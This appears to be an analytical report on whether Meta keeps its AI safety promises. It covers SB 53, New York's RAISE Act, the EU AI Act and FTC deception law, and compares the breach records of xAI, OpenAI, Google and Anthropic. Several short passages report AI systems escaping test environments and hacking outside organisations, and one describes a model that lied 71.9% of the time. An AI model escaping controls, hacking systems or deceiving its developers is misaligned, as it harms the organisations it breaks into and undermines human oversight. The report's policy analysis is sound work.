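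It is less clear which of Meta's models the law covers. Meta spends so much on computing power that it has probably started training at least one model above the limit, which is enough to make it a frontier developer. But the duty to publish a report applies to each frontier model separately. Muse Spark Open may be below the limit because it uses relatively few of its weights for each token. The Wonder models, which have larger bases, are more likely to exceed it.

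A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets its risk thresholds, uses outside testers and protects unreleased weights. The law does not set the thresholds, so Meta writes its own rules, and the state can punish it for breaking them.

This gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, but it also rewards vague wording. Meta promised a report "in a timely manner", and its lawyers could argue about what that means. If Meta had promised one within 14 days, a report on day 15 would violate the law.

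The law does set some deadlines of its own:

- At or before launch: a public report that summarises the model's risk tests, their results and the role of outside testers
- Within 15 days of discovery: a report to the state on any "critical safety incident" (within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury)
- Within 30 days: any material change to the framework, with a justification
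- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule: a confidential summary of the risks from the company's own use of its models

Several of these are stricter than Meta's framework, in which Meta promises to give the authorities a summary of internal risks only "as appropriate". Meta's promise to publish reports also might not cover a model that only a few partners can use. SB 53 would cover it, because the law treats a model as deployed when a company lets any third party use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

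The launch report only has to contain summaries, though, and a model card that includes them counts. Even if SB 53 covers Muse Spark Open, the model card Meta published on launch day may have met this requirement.

The rule on changes also allows a delay before outsiders learn of them. A company could apparently loosen its framework, release a model under the new version the next day and publish that version four weeks later. Meta was using a renamed framework by 15 October 2026. If it had changed anything material, it had to publish the new text and explain the change by 14 November at the latest.

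Employees get more protection from the law than from Meta's framework, under which complaints about Wang go to Wang himself. SB 53 requires large developers to let staff who work on these risks complain anonymously, and to share the complaints with officers and directors every quarter. The company can withhold a complaint from an executive accused in it. Those staff can also complain directly to the attorney general and sue if the company retaliates.

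### Small fines and a high bar for incidents

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can seek it. Meta took in about that much revenue every two minutes in the second quarter of 2026. A finding that Meta had broken its own safety rules would also hurt its reputation, which would probably matter more to the company than the fine.

The law also doesn't cover many accidents. A critical safety incident generally has to involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

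In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. California said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law, according to Mission Local's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The hack by Muse Spark 1.1 that Meta disclosed in August probably didn't meet the threshold either.

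Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, the year before he signed SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both, told Mission Local that the original draft would have been better. *Regulating the Frontier*, a report from the Washington think tank AEI, defends the lighter approach on the grounds that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. That is a good reason to keep test thresholds out of law, but not to define incidents narrowly, because a state would learn which rules it needs from reports of smaller accidents.

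*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) supports the law's basic approach, in which companies design their own safeguards and the state checks their claims. But it says California should get better at evaluating models and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. California may soon go further. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes a December 2026 proposal for "speed limits" on AI development.

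### Whether SB 53 treats open and closed models alike

SB 53 treats open and closed models almost identically. Its definition of deployment includes letting other people copy or modify a model, so publishing weights counts just as selling access does. SB 1047 would have been harsher on open models in practice, because it required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Critics called this requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, and legislators left it out of SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

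Meta's safety framework can require more reporting than SB 53's own reporting rule when Meta sells a model first and publishes the weights later. SB 53 requires a new launch report only for a new model or a "substantially modified" one, so Meta might owe no second report under that rule if it published exactly the weights it had been selling. However, Meta promises in its framework to update its report when a move to open release materially changes the risks. Because SB 53 requires Meta to comply with its framework, the state could enforce that promise.

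The law also affects Meta's best defence of Muse Spark Open, that people could already download models just as dangerous. When a company assesses catastrophic risk, SB 53 lets it disregard information only if people can find it in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". This exception would cover what is in a textbook, but not an answer that people can otherwise get only from Kimi K3. Meta might still argue that its model would not "materially contribute" to a disaster if criminals had an equally good alternative.

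### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so Meta cannot have violated it yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The legislature then amended it to match California's law more closely, and she signed the final version in March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

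New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish a framework, adhere to it, and report safety incidents (Davis Polk, *New York joins California*). It applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), which would include nearly anything Meta sells. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, as in California (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Because the amendments follow California's approach, the law probably also treats open and closed models alike.

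The main difference between New York's law and California's SB 53 is who enforces them. New York gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules as well as enforce them, while California's legislators removed a similar power for the attorney general from SB 53. New York's regulator could therefore clarify vague duties without waiting for a new law. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI.

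### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties that do not depend on what Meta has promised. Every developer of a general-purpose model must meet transparency and copyright requirements, and developers of models with "systemic risk" must also meet safety and security standards. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* gives the threshold for systemic risk as 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

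More of Meta's models are therefore likely to qualify under the EU's rules. Llama 3.1 405B used enough computing power in training to pass the EU's threshold but not California's. Muse Spark Open would reach the EU's threshold after about 40 trillion tokens of pretraining, and after fewer once reinforcement learning is counted.

Article 53 of the Act exempts open models from some of the documentation that developers owe the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. The Next Web's *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (2026) explains that the licence must be free and open, and that the weights, architecture and usage information must be public. Muse Glimmer, under the Apache 2.0 licence, has the best claim to this exemption. Muse Spark Open would probably not qualify even if it were less powerful, because its licence requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate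 agreement.

The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, as Constantin pointed out when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3. This makes sense, because publishing a model gives people much of the information that the documents would contain but doesn't show that the model is safe. The Next Web therefore exaggerated in October when it wrote that publishing Muse Wonder's weights would determine Meta's obligations under the Act. A model that powerful almost certainly carries systemic risk as the Act defines it, so Meta would have the same obligations whether or not it published the weights.

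Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers. The Next Web reported that month that fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Meta's revenue stayed at its second-quarter 2026 level for a full year, 3% would be about $7.3 billion. This is the only penalty in these laws large enough to affect a decision about when to launch a flagship model.

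### The code Meta refused to sign

The Act requires developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but does not specify how. In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice to fill that gap. Eight days later, Meta said it would not sign.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He objected that the EU's AI code created legal uncertainties for developers and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). Meta does not appear to have changed its position since.

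Meta avoided a set of public commitments by refusing to sign the code, but it still has to obey the Act. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) notes that the company must find its own way to comply, while the Commission uses the code as its benchmark. A company that signed, as OpenAI said it would, can show that it took the code's measures. Meta has to show that its own methods meet the Act's requirements, and officials will probably compare them with the code. If Meta tests for biological risks differently, for example, it would have to explain why its tests are good enough.

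Kaplan's complaint that the code goes beyond the Act may have merit, since a voluntary code shouldn't add new law. His complaint about uncertainty seems weaker, because a company that rejects the official benchmark is less sure what the regulator will accept. The Commission had also confirmed that signatories could opt out of particular chapters, so Meta could have signed only the chapters it agreed with.

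### Misleading statements

No federal law requires an American AI developer to publish a safety framework. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, and this power could apply to a safety promise. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision.

Suppose Meta told businesses that it monitored all use of Muse Wonder for attempted cyberattacks, but had switched the monitoring off. A bank might have chosen the model because of that assurance. The FTC could act even though no law required Meta to monitor anything.

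But a broken promise is not always a deception. If Meta sincerely planned to publish a report in October and then fell behind, its original statement was not a lie. The FTC would have a stronger case if Meta had never intended to publish the report, or kept telling customers the report was on schedule after learning that it was not. Statements such as Zuckerberg's promise to be "careful" are too vague to prove false.

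The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It obtains an order against the conduct, then seeks penalties if the company violates the order. In 2019, Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated an earlier order about its users' privacy. That case also shows that the FTC's power covers free products, which matters for open models. By autumn 2026, the FTC was investigating OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

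States have similar powers. In November 2026, California's attorney general used them to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control while ignoring its own internal policies. The caption cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. No court has ruled on the allegations yet, but if the state wins, it could use the same argument against any developer whose safety assurances don't match its conduct.

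In the same month, Public Citizen and three other private groups sued Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX under the unfair competition law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for a court order rather than damages. Private groups can't seek SB 53's fines, but the older law gives them another way to sue.

SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its framework, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. The ban covers claims like Meta's October statement that Muse Spark Open "met the thresholds our framework requires for release," if the model is large enough for the law to apply.

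### A report that comes a month late

Suppose that on 1 March 2027, when New York's law is in force, Meta launches a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The company publishes nothing about the model's risks until 1 April.

| Law | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Violation; fine of up to $1 million | Same |
| RAISE Act | Probably a violation; fine of up to $1 million | Probably the same |
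| EU AI Act | Violation only if Meta also failed to give officials the required documents or to assess and reduce the risks | Same, because the exemption doesn't apply |
| FTC's power over deception | Violation only if Meta misled customers, for example by saying the report was already out | Same |

Meta could avoid the California violation by publishing a model card on 1 March with the required summaries, even if the full report came a month later. The state could then argue only that the delay broke Meta's promise of a "timely" report.

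During March, a regulator could do more about the closed model than the open one. If officials suspected the closed model was dangerous, the Commission could restrict its sale in the EU until Meta had dealt with the problem. With the open model, the Commission could stop Meta from distributing more copies there, but people who had already downloaded the weights would still have them. California ties fines to the severity of the violation, so it could reasonably seek a larger fine over the open model.

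Meta's overdue report on Muse Spark Open would make a weaker case than this example. The model may be too small for SB 53, Meta published a model card on the day of release, and it promised the full report only "soon", so California could probably do little about the delay. The European Commission could do more if the model counts as a systemic risk, because it could evaluate the model itself without waiting for Meta to publish.

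## How does Meta's record compare with those of other leading developers?

Meta has one of the best records among leading developers if only clear breaches count. xAI has broken at least two plainly worded promises, and a watchdog accuses OpenAI of breaking its own rules several times, but nobody has shown that Meta has broken a testable promise. This comparison makes Meta look better than it should, because Meta has promised less than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and in vaguer terms.

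### Why counting breaches misleads

Counting broken promises favors companies that make few promises. Suppose one developer makes 20 testable promises and breaks 4, while another makes 5 and breaks 1. The first has four times as many breaches, and journalists would probably call it the worse offender. But both broke 20% of their promises, and the first kept 16 while the second kept only 4.

The breach rates are rough estimates because they are based on so few promises. For a company that broke 4 of 20 promises, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 6% to 44%. For one that broke 1 of 5, it is about 1% to 72%.

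A short clean record proves surprisingly little too. If a company breaks a share p of its promises, and each promise is independent of the others, its chance of keeping n in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that brings this chance down to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is about 39% for 6 promises and about 14% for 20. A developer that breaks more than a third of its promises could therefore, with some luck, have kept its first six. It would have to keep 59 promises in a row to bring the limit below 5%.

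Real promises aren't independent. One overworked team may write all of a company's safety reports, so if one is late, the next probably will be too. Six reports from that team are weaker evidence than six unrelated promises would be, so the true limit is higher than 39%.

### Clear breaches at xAI

In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft safety framework and said it would release a revised version "within three months", by 10 May. xAI let the deadline pass without acknowledging it on its official channels, according to *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*. *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) credits the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, with pointing this out. xAI published the fuller framework in August, about three months late.

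This is a clear breach, because xAI committed to a specific document by a specific date and missed the date. The delay also left xAI without finished rules when it launched Grok 4 in July, since the draft applied only to future models that the company had not begun to develop. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, criticised the model for its missing safety report.

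xAI broke its new framework within about a week. The company had set a limit on dishonesty, which Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes as a ban on deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on the MASK honesty test. xAI then released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time.

xAI explained in the model card that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a "general-purpose assistant", so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns", according to a passage quoted in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. It also considered the model less capable of harm than Grok 4. Those may be good reasons to think the risk was low, but xAI had not made an exception for coding models. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) also describes a model that edits files and runs code by itself, where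 dishonesty could do more damage than in a chat. xAI's next case, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just within the limit.

xAI broke a firm promise by releasing a model that lies 71.9% of the time. Meta could have released the same model without breaking a promise, because it avoided making a firm one. The model would probably fall short of the 40% honesty score in Meta's framework, but Meta calls that figure illustrative.

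xAI has since written another framework. In the document, dated 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) states that it complies with SB 53, so California could fine the company if it ignores one of its own limits again.

### Disputed cases at OpenAI

OpenAI's main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, requires extra safeguards for models with a "high" level of hacking ability. These are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for hacking. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had skipped these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

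OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI also conceded that it had no definitive test of long-term independence and relied on substitutes.

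OpenAI's reading may be what its staff had always meant, but the company published it along with the model, so outsiders had no chance to object before the release. A company should get credit for announcing a policy change only if it does so before it needs the change.

The second case is stronger. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet SB 53. In it, the company promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but published no tiers for any of them.

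OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, where it gave Astra the highest rating for hacking. It said the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". SB 53 makes that document binding, though OpenAI's description makes it sound like a guide. The older framework also has no assessment of loss of control, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but if it did not, it broke its promise.

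Counts of breaches can also be arbitrary. In this case, OpenAI's single decision to leave out the tiers meant that three releases lacked a total of twelve ratings, so a critic could report one breach, three or twelve.

### Late and missing information from Google

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all signed the same voluntary commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The companies promised to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it, and to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments took part.

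Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to everyone on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, shows what followed. A Google manager said in early April that the company had not published a model card because the release was "experimental". The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the launch, and did not mention outside testing. Google added a reference to "third party external testers" twelve days later but did not name them.

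Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had also gone back on a promise it made to the White House in 2023. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the episode "a troubling breach of trust". Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that Google said it was meeting its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was among the testers of Gemini 2.5.

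Google's delay in publishing the card is the weaker complaint, because the Seoul promises that PauseAI quotes set no publication date. PauseAI says only that Google violated the "spirit" of the first promise. Meta's overdue report on Muse Spark Open should be judged the same way, so both companies count as late rather than as having broken a promise. Google's silence about government testing is harder to excuse, because the company had promised to explain it and did not answer when reporters asked in April. Its August statement, five months after the launch, provided part of the missing information.

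A second dispute concerns Google's framework, which calls for new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, then added that it had done further evaluations. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on that model.

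If Google did run the extra evaluations, it kept its promise as worded, which was to evaluate, not necessarily to publish the results. Meta was more open about a similar product, Contemplating mode, for which it published a separate safety report.

### Anthropic's small breaches and large change

Anthropic has admitted small breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of this kind. The policy required the company to test its models every three months. According to ConductAtlas, an archive of company policies, Anthropic disclosed in a review of its own compliance that it had finished one round of tests three days late, among a few other shortcomings.

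Ranking Anthropic below Meta for this missed deadline, as a strict count of breaches would, makes no sense because Meta's reports have no fixed deadline. The breach is also public only because Anthropic looked for it and reported it.

A more serious question concerns the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold the company accountable. Time, citing Anthropic's general counsel and incorporation documents, had reported that the trust would appoint three of the company's five directors by November 2024. The trust appears to have missed that target, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

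Anthropic's largest retreat was a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time that the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

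Anthropic announced the change, so it was not a breach. The blogger thezvi gives the best defence of this distinction in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that a company that won't keep a promise shows more integrity by withdrawing it openly than by quietly breaking it later. Even so, people who had trusted Anthropic because it said it would pause had less reason to trust it in March than in January.

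Thezvi adds that the worst option is to change the rules silently just before a release. Meta did announce its revised framework, but only on the day it launched Muse Spark, and a change made months earlier would have looked better.

Anthropic also keeps two sets of rules. Before SB 53 took effect, it published the Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes this document as much less detailed than the scaling policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. Anthropic can therefore abandon the scaling policy's detailed promises without much legal risk. OpenAI, by contrast, put a promise about loss of control in its legal document that was missing from its voluntary one, and then seems not to have kept it.

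### Accidents during testing

Like OpenAI and Meta, Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines had been set up wrongly and were online. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that three Claude models got into the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when another company's disclosure led it to check its records.

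Like Meta's August hack, these incidents were accidents and shouldn't be counted as broken promises. But an accident can still reveal a broken promise. For example, if a company had promised to review its test records every week, going three months without noticing a break-in would be good evidence that it hadn't done so.

### Meta in early 2025

When Meta was still publishing the weights of its best models, it had made few safety promises of its own. Most of the commitments outsiders could hold it to came from agreements it shared with competitors.

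The companies are easiest to compare fairly for the period up to the end of 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight promises they had made to the White House, most of them in 2023. The researchers split the promises into 30 yes-or-no criteria, the same for every company, and looked for public evidence from that period that each company had met them. OpenAI met 25, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Meta 20. The average company met 16.

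The researchers used only what companies disclosed about themselves, so a company that did the work without disclosing it would score zero. An unmet criterion therefore isn't necessarily a breach. The scoring also involved some judgement, since two scorers working separately agreed on only about three quarters of the 480 scores before discussing the rest.

Part of Meta's low score came from its openness. Meta and ten other companies met none of the three criteria on protecting model weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic each met two. The commitment to protect weights covered only proprietary and unreleased ones, so it mattered less for a company that planned to release its weights, though Meta still had to protect them until then. Excluding those three criteria narrows OpenAI's lead over Meta from 17 percentage points to 11, with OpenAI meeting 23 of 27 (85%) and Meta 20 of 27 (74%).

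Meta published a framework in February 2025, as it had promised in Seoul. Later that month, The Midas Project (2025) listed it with xAI and Mistral among the companies that had not fully kept their Seoul promises. In April, Meta released Llama 4 with a model card that Nolan described as about as brief as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 that spring, saying it was "not a frontier model". Meta was therefore part of a general decline in reporting, and its record was not obviously the worst.

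| Developer | Clear breaches by mid-2025 | Disputed, possible or late | White House criteria met by end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | No report on GPT-4.1 | 83% |
| Anthropic | A few minor ones, self-reported | Trust's appointment of directors | 80% |
| Google | None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% |
| Meta | None | Parts of the Seoul promises | 67% |
| xAI | Missed framework deadline | None included | Did not sign |

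### Meta in late 2026

Now that Meta has both closed and open models, it has many more promises to keep. Six of the promises it has made since April 2026 have had clear outcomes, and it kept all six. It published timely reports on Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1, disclosed unflattering results, explained what it left out, resumed open releases and published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2.

By the formula above, keeping six out of six promises is compatible with a true breach rate of up to about 39%. Three reports could also change Meta's record. If Meta never published the reports on Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3, it broke 2 promises out of 8, or 25%. If the overdue report on Muse Spark Open also counts as a broken promise, the total is 3 out of 9, or 33%.

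The best available comparison of the strength of companies' promises comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI. Twice a year, it has a panel of experts grade developers on their safety practices. The last column below shows the panel's July 2026 grades for safety frameworks, from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The other columns cover events since mid-2025.

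| Developer | Clear breaches | Disputed, possible or late | Safety framework grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None found | None found | B- |
| OpenAI | None | GPT-5.3-Codex; missing risk tiers | C+ |
| Google | None | Deep Think | C |
| Meta | None | Reports on Muse Spark 1.2, 1.3 and Open | C- |
| xAI | Honesty limit | Grok 4 report | D |

The panel gave Meta a D+ for overall safety, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the rise alongside xAI's fall from fourth to seventh. Meta's score improved from 1.10 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 1.32, on a scale where 4.0 is an A. But Meta would have come fourth even with its old score, because xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai, which had both been just ahead of it, dropped below 0.9. Google, in third place, scored much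 higher, at 2.01.

The panel stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its grades don't reflect Meta's detailed report on Muse Spark 1.1 or the lack of a report on Muse Spark Open. The first would probably help Meta's record, but the second would not.

The panel also considered Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but said the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that stops someone from criticising the company. Outsiders depend on employees to reveal many breaches, so discouraging criticism may make the rest of Meta's record look better than it is.

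### How the ranking changes

Meta is tied for first in number of clear breaches in both periods. It met the smallest share of the White House criteria among the four companies that signed, and its framework is the fourth strongest of five.

The first of these measures deserves the least weight. Watchdogs collect broken promises and rarely record kept ones, so the known cases don't show what share of their promises OpenAI or Google has broken. Watchdogs also pay more attention to some companies than others. Gallagher's article covers OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic but includes no case from Meta, and all the models it discusses came out before Muse Spark. Meta had released no new flagship in the year before Muse Spark, so it had few chances to break a promise about one.

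The White House scores are measured against a defined total, but they are old and measure disclosure as much as conduct. The framework grades are more recent, but a strong framework does little if the company ignores it. For example, xAI's honesty limit was more precise than almost anything in Meta's framework, but it failed the first time it was tested.

Comparing Meta with its own past is more informative than comparing it with other developers. In early 2025 it told the public little about its models' dangers, and it has since published long reports that include embarrassing results. Its record on reporting is plainly better now, because it made promises that it could have failed to keep and kept most of those that outsiders can check. A count of clear breaches misses this improvement, since Meta had none in early 2025 and has none now.

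The Future of Life Institute lists Meta with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that have weakened or dropped pledges to pause dangerous work. Meta's original pledge was weaker than Anthropic's, since even its first framework let it continue once safeguards had reduced a critical risk.

### Do new promises punish a company for improving?

Judging companies by whether they keep their promises exposes those that promise more to more criticism. Critics can call Meta's full report on Muse Spark Open late only because Meta offered to publish one. By this standard, Meta might conclude that it was better off in 2025, when it had promised less.

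That objection applies to counts of broken promises but much less to rates. If a developer breaks 1 of its 5 promises, then makes 15 more and breaks 2 of those, its breaches triple but its share of broken promises falls from 20% to 15%. The rate should exclude promises that are not yet due, such as Meta's model spec.

Rates of kept promises are also flawed, because a company can raise its rate by making easy promises. Meta's loose pledge to resume "some" open releases counts as much as its promise to test a maliciously retrained model. A developer that keeps 8 of 10 demanding promises may well deserve more trust than one that keeps 10 of 10 trivial ones. There is no neutral way to weight such different promises, so their strength has to be judged separately.

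Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of these frameworks in 2023, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. He explains that this did not require ironclad commitments, only that falling short would be embarrassing. If critics forgave every broken promise because the company deserved credit for making it, the promises would no longer create that urgency.

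Karnofsky's experience at Anthropic suggests a stronger version of the objection, that a strict promise can tempt a company to test its models less honestly. As Gallagher quotes him, the company's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a dangerous ability could have forced a costly slowdown. He doesn't think Anthropic gave in. But less honest testing would be worse than having no promise, and outsiders might never find out about it.

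Having an outside body set minimum requirements and check the results would help more than punishing companies less, which would relieve that pressure only by weakening their promises. Gallagher compares this to accounting, where an independent board writes the standards that American companies must follow and a federal regulator oversees the board. Even if detailed technical standards would be premature, a short list of common duties, such as publishing a full safety report within 30 days of every frontier release, would make companies' records easier to compare. Meta could no longer avoid a breach by leaving the deadline out of its promise, and OpenAI would not look worse than Meta merely because it had promised more.
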